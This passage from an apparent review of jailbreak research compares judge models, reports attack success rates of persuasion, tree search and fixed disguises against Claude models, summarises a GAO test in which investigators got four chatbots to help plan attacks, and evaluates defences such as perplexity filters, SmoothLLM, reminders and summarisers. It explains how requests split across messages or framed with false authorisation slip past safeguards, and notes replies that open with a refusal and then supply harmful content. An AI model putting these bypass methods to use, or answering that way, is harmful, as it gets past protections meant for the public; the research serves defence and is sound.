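By 2026 researchers had extended the two standards more than replaced them. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on 400 replies that three people had labelled. JADES, a newer method, agreed with the human labels most often, at 92.3%, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. JADES breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. For the onion soup, these might cover the ingredients, quantities and cooking time.

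JADES's lead over StrongREJECT is about 11 replies out of 400, on a set that JADES's own creators assembled. JADES also came first on a second set, which another team built from replies that were not refusals, so its advantage is probably real but small.

Researchers still use the older tools. Luo and Han scored their 2026 experiments with HarmBench's classifier. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes another judge and checks it against human labels from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Judges have improved but still disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that span several messages, two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models.

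Luo and Han's main addition is to give every attack of the same type an equal number of queries per request, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each. This makes the attacks easier to compare, though the query count leaves out other work, such as the hours of computation needed to produce a GCG suffix.

### Reading a reported rate

A success rate like 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts each request received and how often the plain request works when repeated that many times. The rate is also imprecise when few requests are tested. If 46 of 50 requests succeed, the rate is 92%, but sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 81% to 97%.

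The judge's criteria for success also matter, as does whether its verdicts have been checked against human ones for the same attack and target model. General accuracy is not enough if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. The judge also should not be one that guided the attack, as one of GASP's judges did.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the success rate for each number of attempts instead of a single rate. A developer could then see how often an attacker would succeed with one message and with 400, and decide how many failed attempts to allow before blocking an account.

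## Whether the methods still work on current models

Both methods have arguably lost most of their effectiveness. Developers long ago replaced the models tested in the best-known studies. Well-known jailbreak templates now almost never work on the Anthropic models researchers have tested, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave harmful replies to fewer than one in two hundred persuasive messages.

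It is also reasonable to think that jailbreaking remains easy and effective. A helper model drew hundreds of harmful replies from each of three Anthropic models without help from a human expert. Government investigators posing as ordinary users got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots in under 12 hours each.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about old jailbreak texts and the other is mostly about methods for producing new ones. A developer can train a model to refuse a fixed text, but a method can produce a new text for every request, so the developer has to make the model resist messages that nobody has written yet.

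### Persuasion and search against three Claude models

The most direct evidence on persuasion comes from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy violations to cybercrime. The helper models that wrote the attacks were open models that no longer refused any request, and they had only black-box access to the targets.

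The simplest of the four attacks disguised each request in a fixed way, by encoding it, splitting it into pieces or placing it in a ready-made template, such as a DAN-style role-play. In the persuasion attack, the helper reworded each request once without seeing any reply from the target. Franco calls the results persuasive adversarial prompts, but uses the term more broadly than Zeng and colleagues do, to include role-play and hypothetical scenarios.

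The other two attacks, PAIR and TAP, keep rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. TAP ("tree of attacks with pruning") writes several versions at each step, drops the ones that score badly and develops the rest.

During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five models, each from a different company, then judged each flagged reply, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

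| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The PAIR figures cover only about half of the requests. Tree search and persuasion each had one attempt per request on each model, so their figures are shares of both requests and attempts.

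Fixed disguises almost never work against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. In 46,956 attempts on each model, they produced 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. By comparison, the best hand-written prompts of 2023 succeeded in 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Persuasion has held up better. Against Fable 5.1, a single message worked almost as often as a tree search, although the search could send many messages and discard the failures. About half of the successful searches succeeded at the first of three steps. The advantage of searching may therefore come more from trying several versions than from learning from a long run of refusals.

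Zeng and colleagues reported 92% for Llama-2, but they allowed up to 400 prompts per request. Franco allowed one, so the 3.00% for Opus 4.8 does not show that persuasion has nearly stopped working.

If an attacker sent 40 independent versions of each message and every request were equally easy to break, at least one version would work on about 15% of requests to Fable 5, 70% to Opus 4.8 and 96% to Fable 5.1. These figures are upper limits because some requests are harder to break than others, so models may still have improved a lot since 2024. But a low success rate for single messages doesn't show that a model is safe from an attacker who can send 40.

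### How the ranking depends on the judges

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and, by Franco's main measure, the easiest to jailbreak. Franco kept each judge's verdict, so readers can see how the result changes under stricter and more lenient rules. The next table combines persuasion and tree search, for a total of 15,652 attempts on each model.

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
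|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least two | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more must agree. A claim that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8 should therefore state which rule it uses.

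Much of the drop in the last row comes from one judge. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges rated between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful. The result when all five must agree therefore depends largely on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Franco did not do a large-scale comparison of the verdicts with human ones, so it is hard to say whether that judge is too strict or the others are too lenient.

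The lenient rules may also make Fable 5.1 look more resistant to the attacks than it is. The panel saw only the replies that the scoring model had flagged, and Franco used a different scoring model for the tree search on Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies that this model flagged, compared with 54.4% for the tree search on Opus 4.8. The scoring model used on Fable 5.1 may have flagged only clear cases, which would leave few doubtful replies for a lenient rule to count.

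Franco also read a sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasive messages that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of them opened by refusing, objecting or adopting an educational tone, then supplied the content anyway. The restaurant assistant, for example, might say that it could never reveal the onion soup recipe, then list everything a diner might notice in the bowl, with quantities. A judge that searched for refusal phrases would count such a reply as a refusal.

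These replies are also hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on older models, a reply that began with a refusal nearly always remained one, but Fable 5.1 can evidently start with a refusal and still give the answer. It did so in only a fifth of a small sample, which isn't much evidence, but this suggests that training a model to open with a refusal would not be enough to stop it from answering.

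### Prompts that got no answer

The three models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 returned text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in only 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so a model that often returns nothing will look robust. Leaving out the empty replies changes the results for tree search much more than for persuasion.

| Attack, counting only attempts that got a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
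|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One persuasive message | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Tree search now breaks Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 about equally often. Most of Fable 5's advantage under that attack came from its empty replies. The differences under persuasion remain, and persuasion still succeeds against Fable 5.1 nearly 14 times as often as against Fable 5. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasive framing, and much less in their resistance to search.

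The first table is a better guide to how much harmful content gets out, because an attacker gains nothing from a blank reply. The figures without empty replies better show how the model behaves once it engages with a request. If a developer made Fable 5 answer more often, perhaps to reduce over-refusal, the success rate of tree search against it might rise even though the model's judgement had not changed.

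The models also fail on different subjects. When persuasion was combined with tree search, Opus 4.8 was weakest on technical requests, giving harmful replies to 26.7% of those about phishing and ransomware. Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 gave harmful replies to 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those about white-collar crime.

Fable 5.1 is weak mostly on subjects where an honest person might want the same information, which may also be why GPT-3.5 complied so often with requests about fraud. But Fable 5.1 also did badly on insulting and harassing speech, at 27.4%, where a legitimate reason for asking is harder to find.

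### Whether Fable 5.1 is really easier to persuade

The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is flawed because Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer helper model, some months after testing Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together. A better helper would raise the success rate even if the target had stayed the same.

Franco argues that a better helper can't explain the whole difference, because it should strengthen every attack by a similar amount. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the success rate of persuasion rose 18-fold, while that of tree search rose by about three quarters. On requests in the child-safety category, tree search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, a drop that a better helper should not cause.

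The newer helper probably does not affect every attack similarly. A tree search can make up for a poor first draft by writing others, but a one-shot persuasion attack depends entirely on its only draft, so the quality of the helper's writing should matter more for persuasion. But an 18-fold rise seems too large for this explanation alone, especially since both helpers were Qwen models from Alibaba of similar size. Running the newer helper against Fable 5 would settle the question, and Franco has not done that.

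Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1, also covers Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

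Such claims, like the customer telling the restaurant assistant that the head chef has approved the request, are among the most common forms of persuasion. The comparison with Opus 5, which Franco did not test, is not direct evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly better overall than Mythos 5 in the same automated audit. Still, two groups using different tests found that this generation was weaker than some related models when a single message made a bad request look acceptable.

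Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor in conversations of several messages. Anthropic also had not found a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. This is compatible with Franco's results, because a jailbreak can draw out a harmful reply without unlocking the model's most dangerous abilities. Cybersecurity was also one of Fable 5.1's stronger subjects in Franco's tests, with an attack success rate of 1.17%.

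All of these figures describe models that are no longer Anthropic's latest, since the company released a successor in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a reason not to assume, without testing, that a newer version resists persuasion better or worse.

### Safeguards outside the model

Franco sent requests through a programming interface and did not model the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that commercial products use. These would probably lower the success rates. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

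According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 came with a further safeguard that sends queries on some topics to Opus 4.8 instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says its classifiers detect cybersecurity work well enough that Fable 5 performs at about the level of Opus 4.8 on it.

This arrangement does not seem to have operated in Franco's tests. Across the two main attacks, Opus 4.8 gave harmful replies to 9.24% of cybersecurity requests and Fable 5 to 0.28%. If Opus 4.8 had answered Fable 5's cybersecurity requests, the two rates should have been much closer. In ordinary use, a request that the classifier caught would go to a model that Franco found easier to jailbreak, though that model is less capable of doing harm.

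The empty replies may have come from another kind of filter. Franco treats them as refusals by the model, but a model that refuses usually writes at least a sentence. If a classifier stopped those exchanges, it accounts for part of Fable 5's apparent robustness under tree search, and the tests covered more of the deployed system than Franco intended. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether this happened.

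Other features of the method make the rates too low. The panel could reject a reply that the scoring model had wrongly flagged, but it never saw the harmful replies that the scoring model had missed. Franco gave up on testing PAIR against Fable 5.1 because of the cost, and PAIR might have succeeded on requests where the other attacks failed. The rates are therefore best read as estimates of how these models respond to automated attacks through the programming interface, not of what happens on Anthropic's website.

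### Old suffixes and new ones

None of Franco's four attacks used an optimised suffix, so the case against suffixes depends on other evidence. An attacker can reuse a published suffix or run the search again to find a new one, and the two approaches have had very different results.

A study of several kinds of jailbreak on the open model Vicuna-13B recorded a success rate of only about 3% for adversarial suffixes. A reader pointed out that the original GCG paper had reported more than 95%, and suspected that the team had judged success more strictly. The rate was low because the team had relied on existing suffixes to transfer, without optimising them for the model or the requests. When the team optimised a suffix for each request, GCG performed about as well as the other effective jailbreaks in the study.

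Vicuna-13B was no better defended in the first experiment than in the second. The first result alone could have suggested that the model resisted suffixes in general, when it resisted only the ones tested. Any low success rate from copied strings may likewise reflect resistance to only those strings.

Suffixes transferred from a small open model are unlikely to work well on closed models. Transfer had already largely failed on Claude 2 in 2023, and it worked less than 2% of the time in the 2026 tests on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 tests were harder than a chat jailbreak, though, because the suffixes were in material that an AI agent read, not in the user's own message.

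It is less clear whether a more determined attacker could restore transfer by first training an imitation of the target, as Angell and colleagues did. They worked with open models, which are much smaller than the leading closed ones. An imitation of Fable 5.2 would have to copy a far more capable system, and the approach might fail for that reason, or a rough similarity in how the two models handle requests might be enough.

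An attacker can also search for a suffix directly on the closed model, as Basani and Zhang did when they used GASP on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model is several generations old, but their success suggests that a suffix written for its target can work where one copied from another model would fail.

Poor transfer does not protect open models, because anyone can download the weights and run the search directly. But someone who has the weights hardly needs a suffix, since they can remove the model's tendency to refuse altogether, as was done to Franco's helper models. Suffixes mattered in practice mainly because those found on open models seemed to work on closed ones too, and that is the part of the 2023 result that has held up least well.

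### Human testers against four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, wrote in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. In spring 2026, it tested chatbots using people instead of a helper model. Its investigators covertly tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks. GAO's report on the results, *Artificial Intelligence*, became public that November.

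All four chatbots gave the investigators information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two of the attack plans involved a bomb and two involved the electrical grid. Every chatbot at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past these safeguards using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". Each plan took less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

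*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the investigation, describes the method in more detail. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prompts prepared from published sources, including academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then wrote each new message in response to the chatbot's last answer, and this worked. GAO allowed up to 24 working hours for each test, but each took less than half that.

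The failure of the prepared prompts matches what Franco found for fixed disguises, and improvising messages was roughly a manual version of what PAIR's helper does automatically. GAO did not publish its prompts, so an outsider can't tell how much of the success came from persuasion. One hint is Anthropic's concession, quoted by Brinsa, that a determined tester can sometimes succeed "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request", which persuasive rewordings often do.

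GAO's results can't be turned into a success rate, because GAO ran only four tests, one for each chatbot, and the investigators continued until they got what they wanted or ran out of time. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because each chatbot faced only one of the two scenarios and GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and all four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

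The type of account may also have mattered. The investigators began with free accounts and later paid for upgrades to Claude, Gemini and Grok to send more messages. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for paying customers in the United States. The safeguards might have been different in a test through a free account, or through a programming interface like the one Franco used.

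OpenAI's response counted failures by individual reply, whereas GAO judged the test as a whole. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies to the investigators and, in Brinsa's account, found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO counted ChatGPT's only test as a failure because the investigators ended up with a usable plan.

Both counts could be right, because a plan may need only three bad replies, or it may be built from replies that are each acceptable. A customer could ask the restaurant assistant which onions suit a soup, how long to brown them and what goes well in the stock. The assistant is allowed to answer all of these questions, but the customer might still end up with something very close to the secret recipe. No single reply fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, since the assistant would have answered each question anyway.

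FedScoop reports that Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who discussed the tests, said that working out the motive behind a question is still "beyond this technology". That is probably too strong as a general claim, because Fable 5 resisted almost all of the persuasive messages in Franco's tests. But each of those attacks was a single message that asked for everything the attacker wanted. GAO's investigators had hours to split a request across many messages, and a safeguard that checks one message at a time may find nothing to block in any of them.

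## Whether screening or rewriting the prompt stops them

A program placed in front of a model can make a chatbot harder to jailbreak without any retraining. It can block suspicious messages, or rewrite every message before passing it to the model. The restaurant could add such a program to its cooking assistant even if it rents the model from another company and can't see the weights.

SmoothLLM's main attraction is that it needs far fewer queries than the attack it blocks. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) calculate that GCG's default settings use about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically needs no more than 20 to block it. With image classifiers, defences had required more computation than attacks.

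Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) argue in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that attacks on text need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Simple defenses of the kind that failed for image classifiers might therefore be enough to make the search for an attack on text impractical.

This reasoning suits suffixes, which take a lot of computation to find and are easy to break. It fits persuasive messages less well, because a helper model can write one in a single reply and it still makes sense with a few words changed.

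### Screening for improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks any message to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that only the added suffix could trigger the filter. They tried it on GCG prompts using five open models, and at most 1% got through.

A filter that averages over the whole message can miss a short suffix in a long one. Suppose a customer's message has 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. Perplexity averages the logarithms, so the whole message scores

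exp[(180 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 5,000) / 200] ≈ 35

which looks unremarkable. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores every stretch of ten tokens separately and would find the 5,000. It caught every GCG prompt. When they changed GCG to look for probable suffixes too, nearly all the new suffixes passed the plain filter, but no more than about a third passed the windowed one.

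Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small early model, and found that nearly 90% of their GCG prompts scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Code, mathematics, foreign words and spelling mistakes all raised the score, as did messages of only a word or two.

Many of the highest-scoring harmless prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt is always fairly long because it contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length, which greatly reduced false alarms. In the final test it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts.

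### What a small error rate costs

False alarms matter because nearly all prompts are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless prompts a day and 100 with adversarial suffixes. A filter that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless prompts would block 10,000 harmless prompts a day. Only about one in a hundred of the 10,100 flagged prompts would be an attack.

The filters that Jain and colleagues tested flagged considerably more ordinary instructions than this. Averaged over the five models, the plain filter flagged about 6% of them and the windowed filter about 9%. At 9%, the chatbot would block about 90,000 harmless messages a day to stop the same 100 attacks.

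Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking so many users would be untenable. They suggest passing flagged messages to another defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users. Both seem sensible. In the example with a 1% error rate, a slower, more careful check would have to cover only 10,100 messages instead of a million. An attacker who tried hundreds of suffixes would stand out from a customer who once pasted in a line of code.

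### Fluent messages pass the filter

Perplexity filters do not help against persuasion, because a threshold low enough to catch a fluent message would also flag most ordinary customers' messages. Zeng and colleagues left these filters out of their defence tests for this reason. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which did well on GCG, missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. Readable suffixes such as AdvPrompter's should also pass.

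*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later found the same pattern with instructions hidden in material that Google's model reads, rather than in the user's message. Perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The jailbreaks were mostly role-plays and invented scenarios, not prompts built on named persuasion techniques. The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 trials.

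Pratap and colleagues also tried a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a whole conversation. It raised no alert during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks, because a request split into innocent-looking questions contains few signs of harm to add up.

Perplexity filters may block too few attacks to justify the loss in answer quality, even against a mixture of attacks. Luo and Han tested one on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against five attacks, two of which use suffixes. It reduced the attacks' success rates by 19.2% on average. On three other models, it lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 8.9%.

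### Adding typing errors and taking a vote

SmoothLLM relies on the fact that small changes can break a suffix. GCG selects a precise sequence of tokens, and changing a single character can turn one token into several different ones. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%.

The SmoothLLM defence makes several copies of the incoming message and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge classifies each answer as harmful or safe. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns a safe one. Because the changes can fall anywhere in the message, SmoothLLM doesn't need to detect or locate a suffix.

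Suppose that each altered copy independently has a probability α of getting a safe answer. With N copies, the probability that the user gets a safe answer is

P(safe) = Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where t runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If typing errors disable a suffix 80% of the time, ten copies give a safe answer 99.4% of the time.

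But voting exaggerates whichever result is more common, so it can also help an attacker. If a persuasive message survives the typing errors 80% of the time, α is 0.2, and voting over ten altered copies gives a safe answer only about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single altered copy.

Without the method, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 52% on Llama-2. With two copies and the kind of change that worked best on Vicuna, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, they fell below 1%.

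Robey and colleagues also tried SmoothLLM on PAIR, whose prompts are fluent. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. This suggests that random character changes can disrupt fluent prompts as well as gibberish, though half of the attacks on GPT-4 still worked.

Each extra copy of the prompt that SmoothLLM makes needs another run of the model, and the errors it adds to the copies make ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Luo and Han dropped SmoothLLM before testing it against any attack, because four other ways of modifying prompts did less damage to ordinary answers.

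In the tests by Pratap and colleagues, changing characters in fluent jailbreaks made them more successful. One possible reason is that models learn to refuse mainly from correctly written requests, so errors weaken the refusal more than they obscure the question. Another possibility is that the judge counted failed jailbreaks as successful. Robey and colleagues noticed that models often replied to heavily altered prompts by saying the question made no sense, and that several judges counted these replies as jailbreaks.

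Another defence, erase-and-check, relies on the position of a suffix instead of its fragility. It deletes more and more text from the end of a message and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If a suffix is no longer than the maximum deletion, one of these versions will be the plain harmful request. Against such suffixes, the method is therefore mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well on average as the filter does on plain harmful requests. The guarantee doesn't apply to a request framed as a story about a grandmother, because cutting off the end of the message can't separate the request from the story. Pratap and colleagues also tested erase-and-check and found that deleting more text made no difference to the success of fluent jailbreaks.

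### Paraphrasing and retokenising

Paraphrasing a prompt should remove an adversarial suffix because restating the message doesn't require copying the gibberish. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model.

| Target model | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
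| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it could not make a model refuse a request it would have answered without the suffix. Alpaca complied with almost every plain request, so paraphrasing had few refusals to restore. Alpaca complied slightly less often with paraphrased prompts than with plain requests because ChatGPT, which wrote the paraphrases, sometimes refused to reword a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

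Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Sometimes ChatGPT answered the question instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Retokenising is meant to be gentler. It leaves the text unchanged but splits it into smaller tokens, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models can usually still read the result, because their training data contains many misspelled and broken words, but a suffix that depends on particular tokens may stop working.

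Splitting the prompt's words into different tokens lowered GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but the rate did not fall much on Falcon. On Vicuna, it also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse requests made of normal tokens and were worse at refusing the same words split differently. This would also fit the later results with typing errors.

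*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines rewriting with SmoothLLM's vote. It replaces SmoothLLM's character changes with meaning-preserving changes such as paraphrases and summaries, because the character changes gave only moderate protection against PAIR and lowered ordinary performance too much. But a persuasive message works through its meaning, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning may preserve the persuasion too.

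### Defences tested against persuasion

Zeng and colleagues tested most of these methods on their persuasive adversarial prompts and added three of their own. The first uses the system prompt to remind the model that it isn't easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The other two summarise each message and show the target model only the summary. One uses GPT-4 to write the summary, and the other uses a GPT-3.5 model they trained for the task.

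The table gives the share of 50 requests that succeeded within ten trials. The last column is GPT-4's score out of ten on MT-bench, a test of how well a model answers ordinary questions.

| Defence | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rephrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenising | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Dropping random tokens | 82% | 84% | 80% | Not reported |
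| Having the model assess the reply (RAIN) | 60% | 70% | 88% | Not reported |
| SmoothLLM, three versions | 92% | 76–88% | 80–86% | Not reported |
| Reminder | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by the trained model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

SmoothLLM, which stopped nearly all GCG attacks, had no effect on persuasion against Llama-2 and little effect against GPT-4. With the other detection methods, persuasion still succeeded on at least 80% of requests to GPT-4. Rephrasing the prompt helped more, but persuasion still succeeded on 60% of requests to GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 54% PAIR achieved against GPT-4 with no defence, although PAIR had only three rounds.

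These rates may make the defences look weaker than they are. An attacker who can send up to 400 prompts per request needs only one to get through, so a defence could block most prompts and still barely change the rates. It might still be worth having on a chatbot that suspends an account after a few suspicious messages.

Rephrasing and retokenising prompts protected Llama-2 better than the GPT models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at understanding altered text. If so, part of Llama-2's protection came from confusing the model, and that part would disappear as models improved. When Jain and colleagues retokenised a request very heavily, Vicuna replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

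### Reminders

The reminder seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. It cut the success rate of persuasion from 92% to 38% on GPT-4 and from 94% to 12% on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4's score on ordinary questions dropped by only 0.12. It also needs no second model. Reminders should work because the system prompt is part of the input, and words about refusing make the model more likely to refuse.

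But MT-bench doesn't show whether the reminder made GPT-4 ignore users' honest reasons for a request. A cooking assistant told to resist persuasion might answer ordinary cooking questions as well as before, but refuse to tell a customer with an allergy what is in the onion soup. A fair test would include harmless requests that depend on what users say about themselves.

More recent results for reminders differ widely. Niloy and Rahaman used a reminder to refuse harmful requests however the user framed or encoded them. With the reminder in place, jailbreaks of Mistral-7B succeeded 10% of the time instead of 50%, and those of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5% of the time instead of 45%. Luo and Han found that a reminder reduced jailbreak success by only 18.1% on average and made ordinary answers 6.7% worse.

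The attacks probably explain much of the difference. Niloy and Rahaman sent each of 20 role-play and encoded prompts once and scored the replies with their faulty list of refusal phrases. Luo and Han's attackers had 5 to 80 queries per request and used stronger disguises. Neither test of reminders included persuasive adversarial prompts, and Niloy and Rahaman didn't check whether the reminder caused over-refusal.

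Niloy and Rahaman's other results also show how much a defence's effect can depend on the model. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but the rate rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise is only two extra successes in 20 prompts and could easily be chance, but the fall on Llama is harder to attribute to chance.

There is less evidence on newer commercial models. Luo and Han used a reminder on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only together with several safeguard classifiers, so the reminder's separate effect is unknown.

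### Summarising the request

Summarizing a prompt counters persuasion more directly than paraphrasing it does. A paraphrase of the grandmother message still mentions the grandmother, but a summary reduces it to its central question, "What is the recipe for the house onion soup?", which the assistant can already refuse.

The trained summariser reduced persuasion's success rate to between 2% and 4% on all three models. It also worked on attacks it had not been trained on. GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 86% to 8%, and PAIR's on GPT-4 fell from 54% to 6%. Hand-written role-play templates had jailbroken Claude 2 in 376 of 3,850 attempts, but none worked after summarising.

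The summariser is probably less effective against persuasion than this result suggests. Zeng and colleagues trained it partly on 50 persuasive prompts from the 230 they had used to train the helper model, so its training included examples of the style it would face. A helper trained on other prompts, or one given feedback on which summaries got through, might succeed more often.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that these results point to a link between persuasion and other jailbreaks, and that even a gibberish suffix might be a persuasive message that only models understand. The summariser is poor evidence for this. It removes both a suffix and a story because neither is part of the central question, which doesn't show how either one affects the model.

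The reminder is more interesting, because it reduced GCG's success on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0% even though it left the suffix in place. But the reminder might have made GPT-3.5 more likely to refuse requests in general. Comparing it with a reminder that didn't mention persuasion would help settle this.

Of the methods in the table, summarising harms ordinary answers the most. GPT-4's score fell from 8.97 to 6.65 with the trained summariser, and Claude 2's from 8.10 to 6.03. Zeng and colleagues propose training on more harmless messages, which might avoid some of this loss. But users often include details because the answer depends on them. If a customer writes that they are allergic to celery and asks whether the onion soup is safe, a summariser that keeps only the question removes the fact the assistant needs to answer it. Keeping such details would also let through an allergy that someone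 has invented to get the recipe.

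## Whether training and separate classifiers stop them

Perplexity filters and summarisers work on the prompt without changing the model. A developer can also train the model to refuse even when a suffix or a persuasive message reaches it intact, or run a safeguard classifier that reads requests and replies and blocks the harmful ones.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) favours changing the model over putting filters around it. The paper calls such filters cumbersome, expensive and often still vulnerable, and argues that a model that can't produce harmful text doesn't need them. Andy Zou also led the 2023 suffix paper.

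One argument for separate systems is that the model has conflicting aims. The restaurant's assistant has to be helpful and guard the onion soup recipe, while a classifier only has to recognise the recipe. A suffix tuned to the assistant may not affect the classifier, and the restaurant can replace the classifier without retraining the assistant.

### Training on attacks

For language models, adversarial training means attacking the model during training and looking for the weights θ that minimise

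E[ max L(θ, x′) ], where x′ ranges over N(x)

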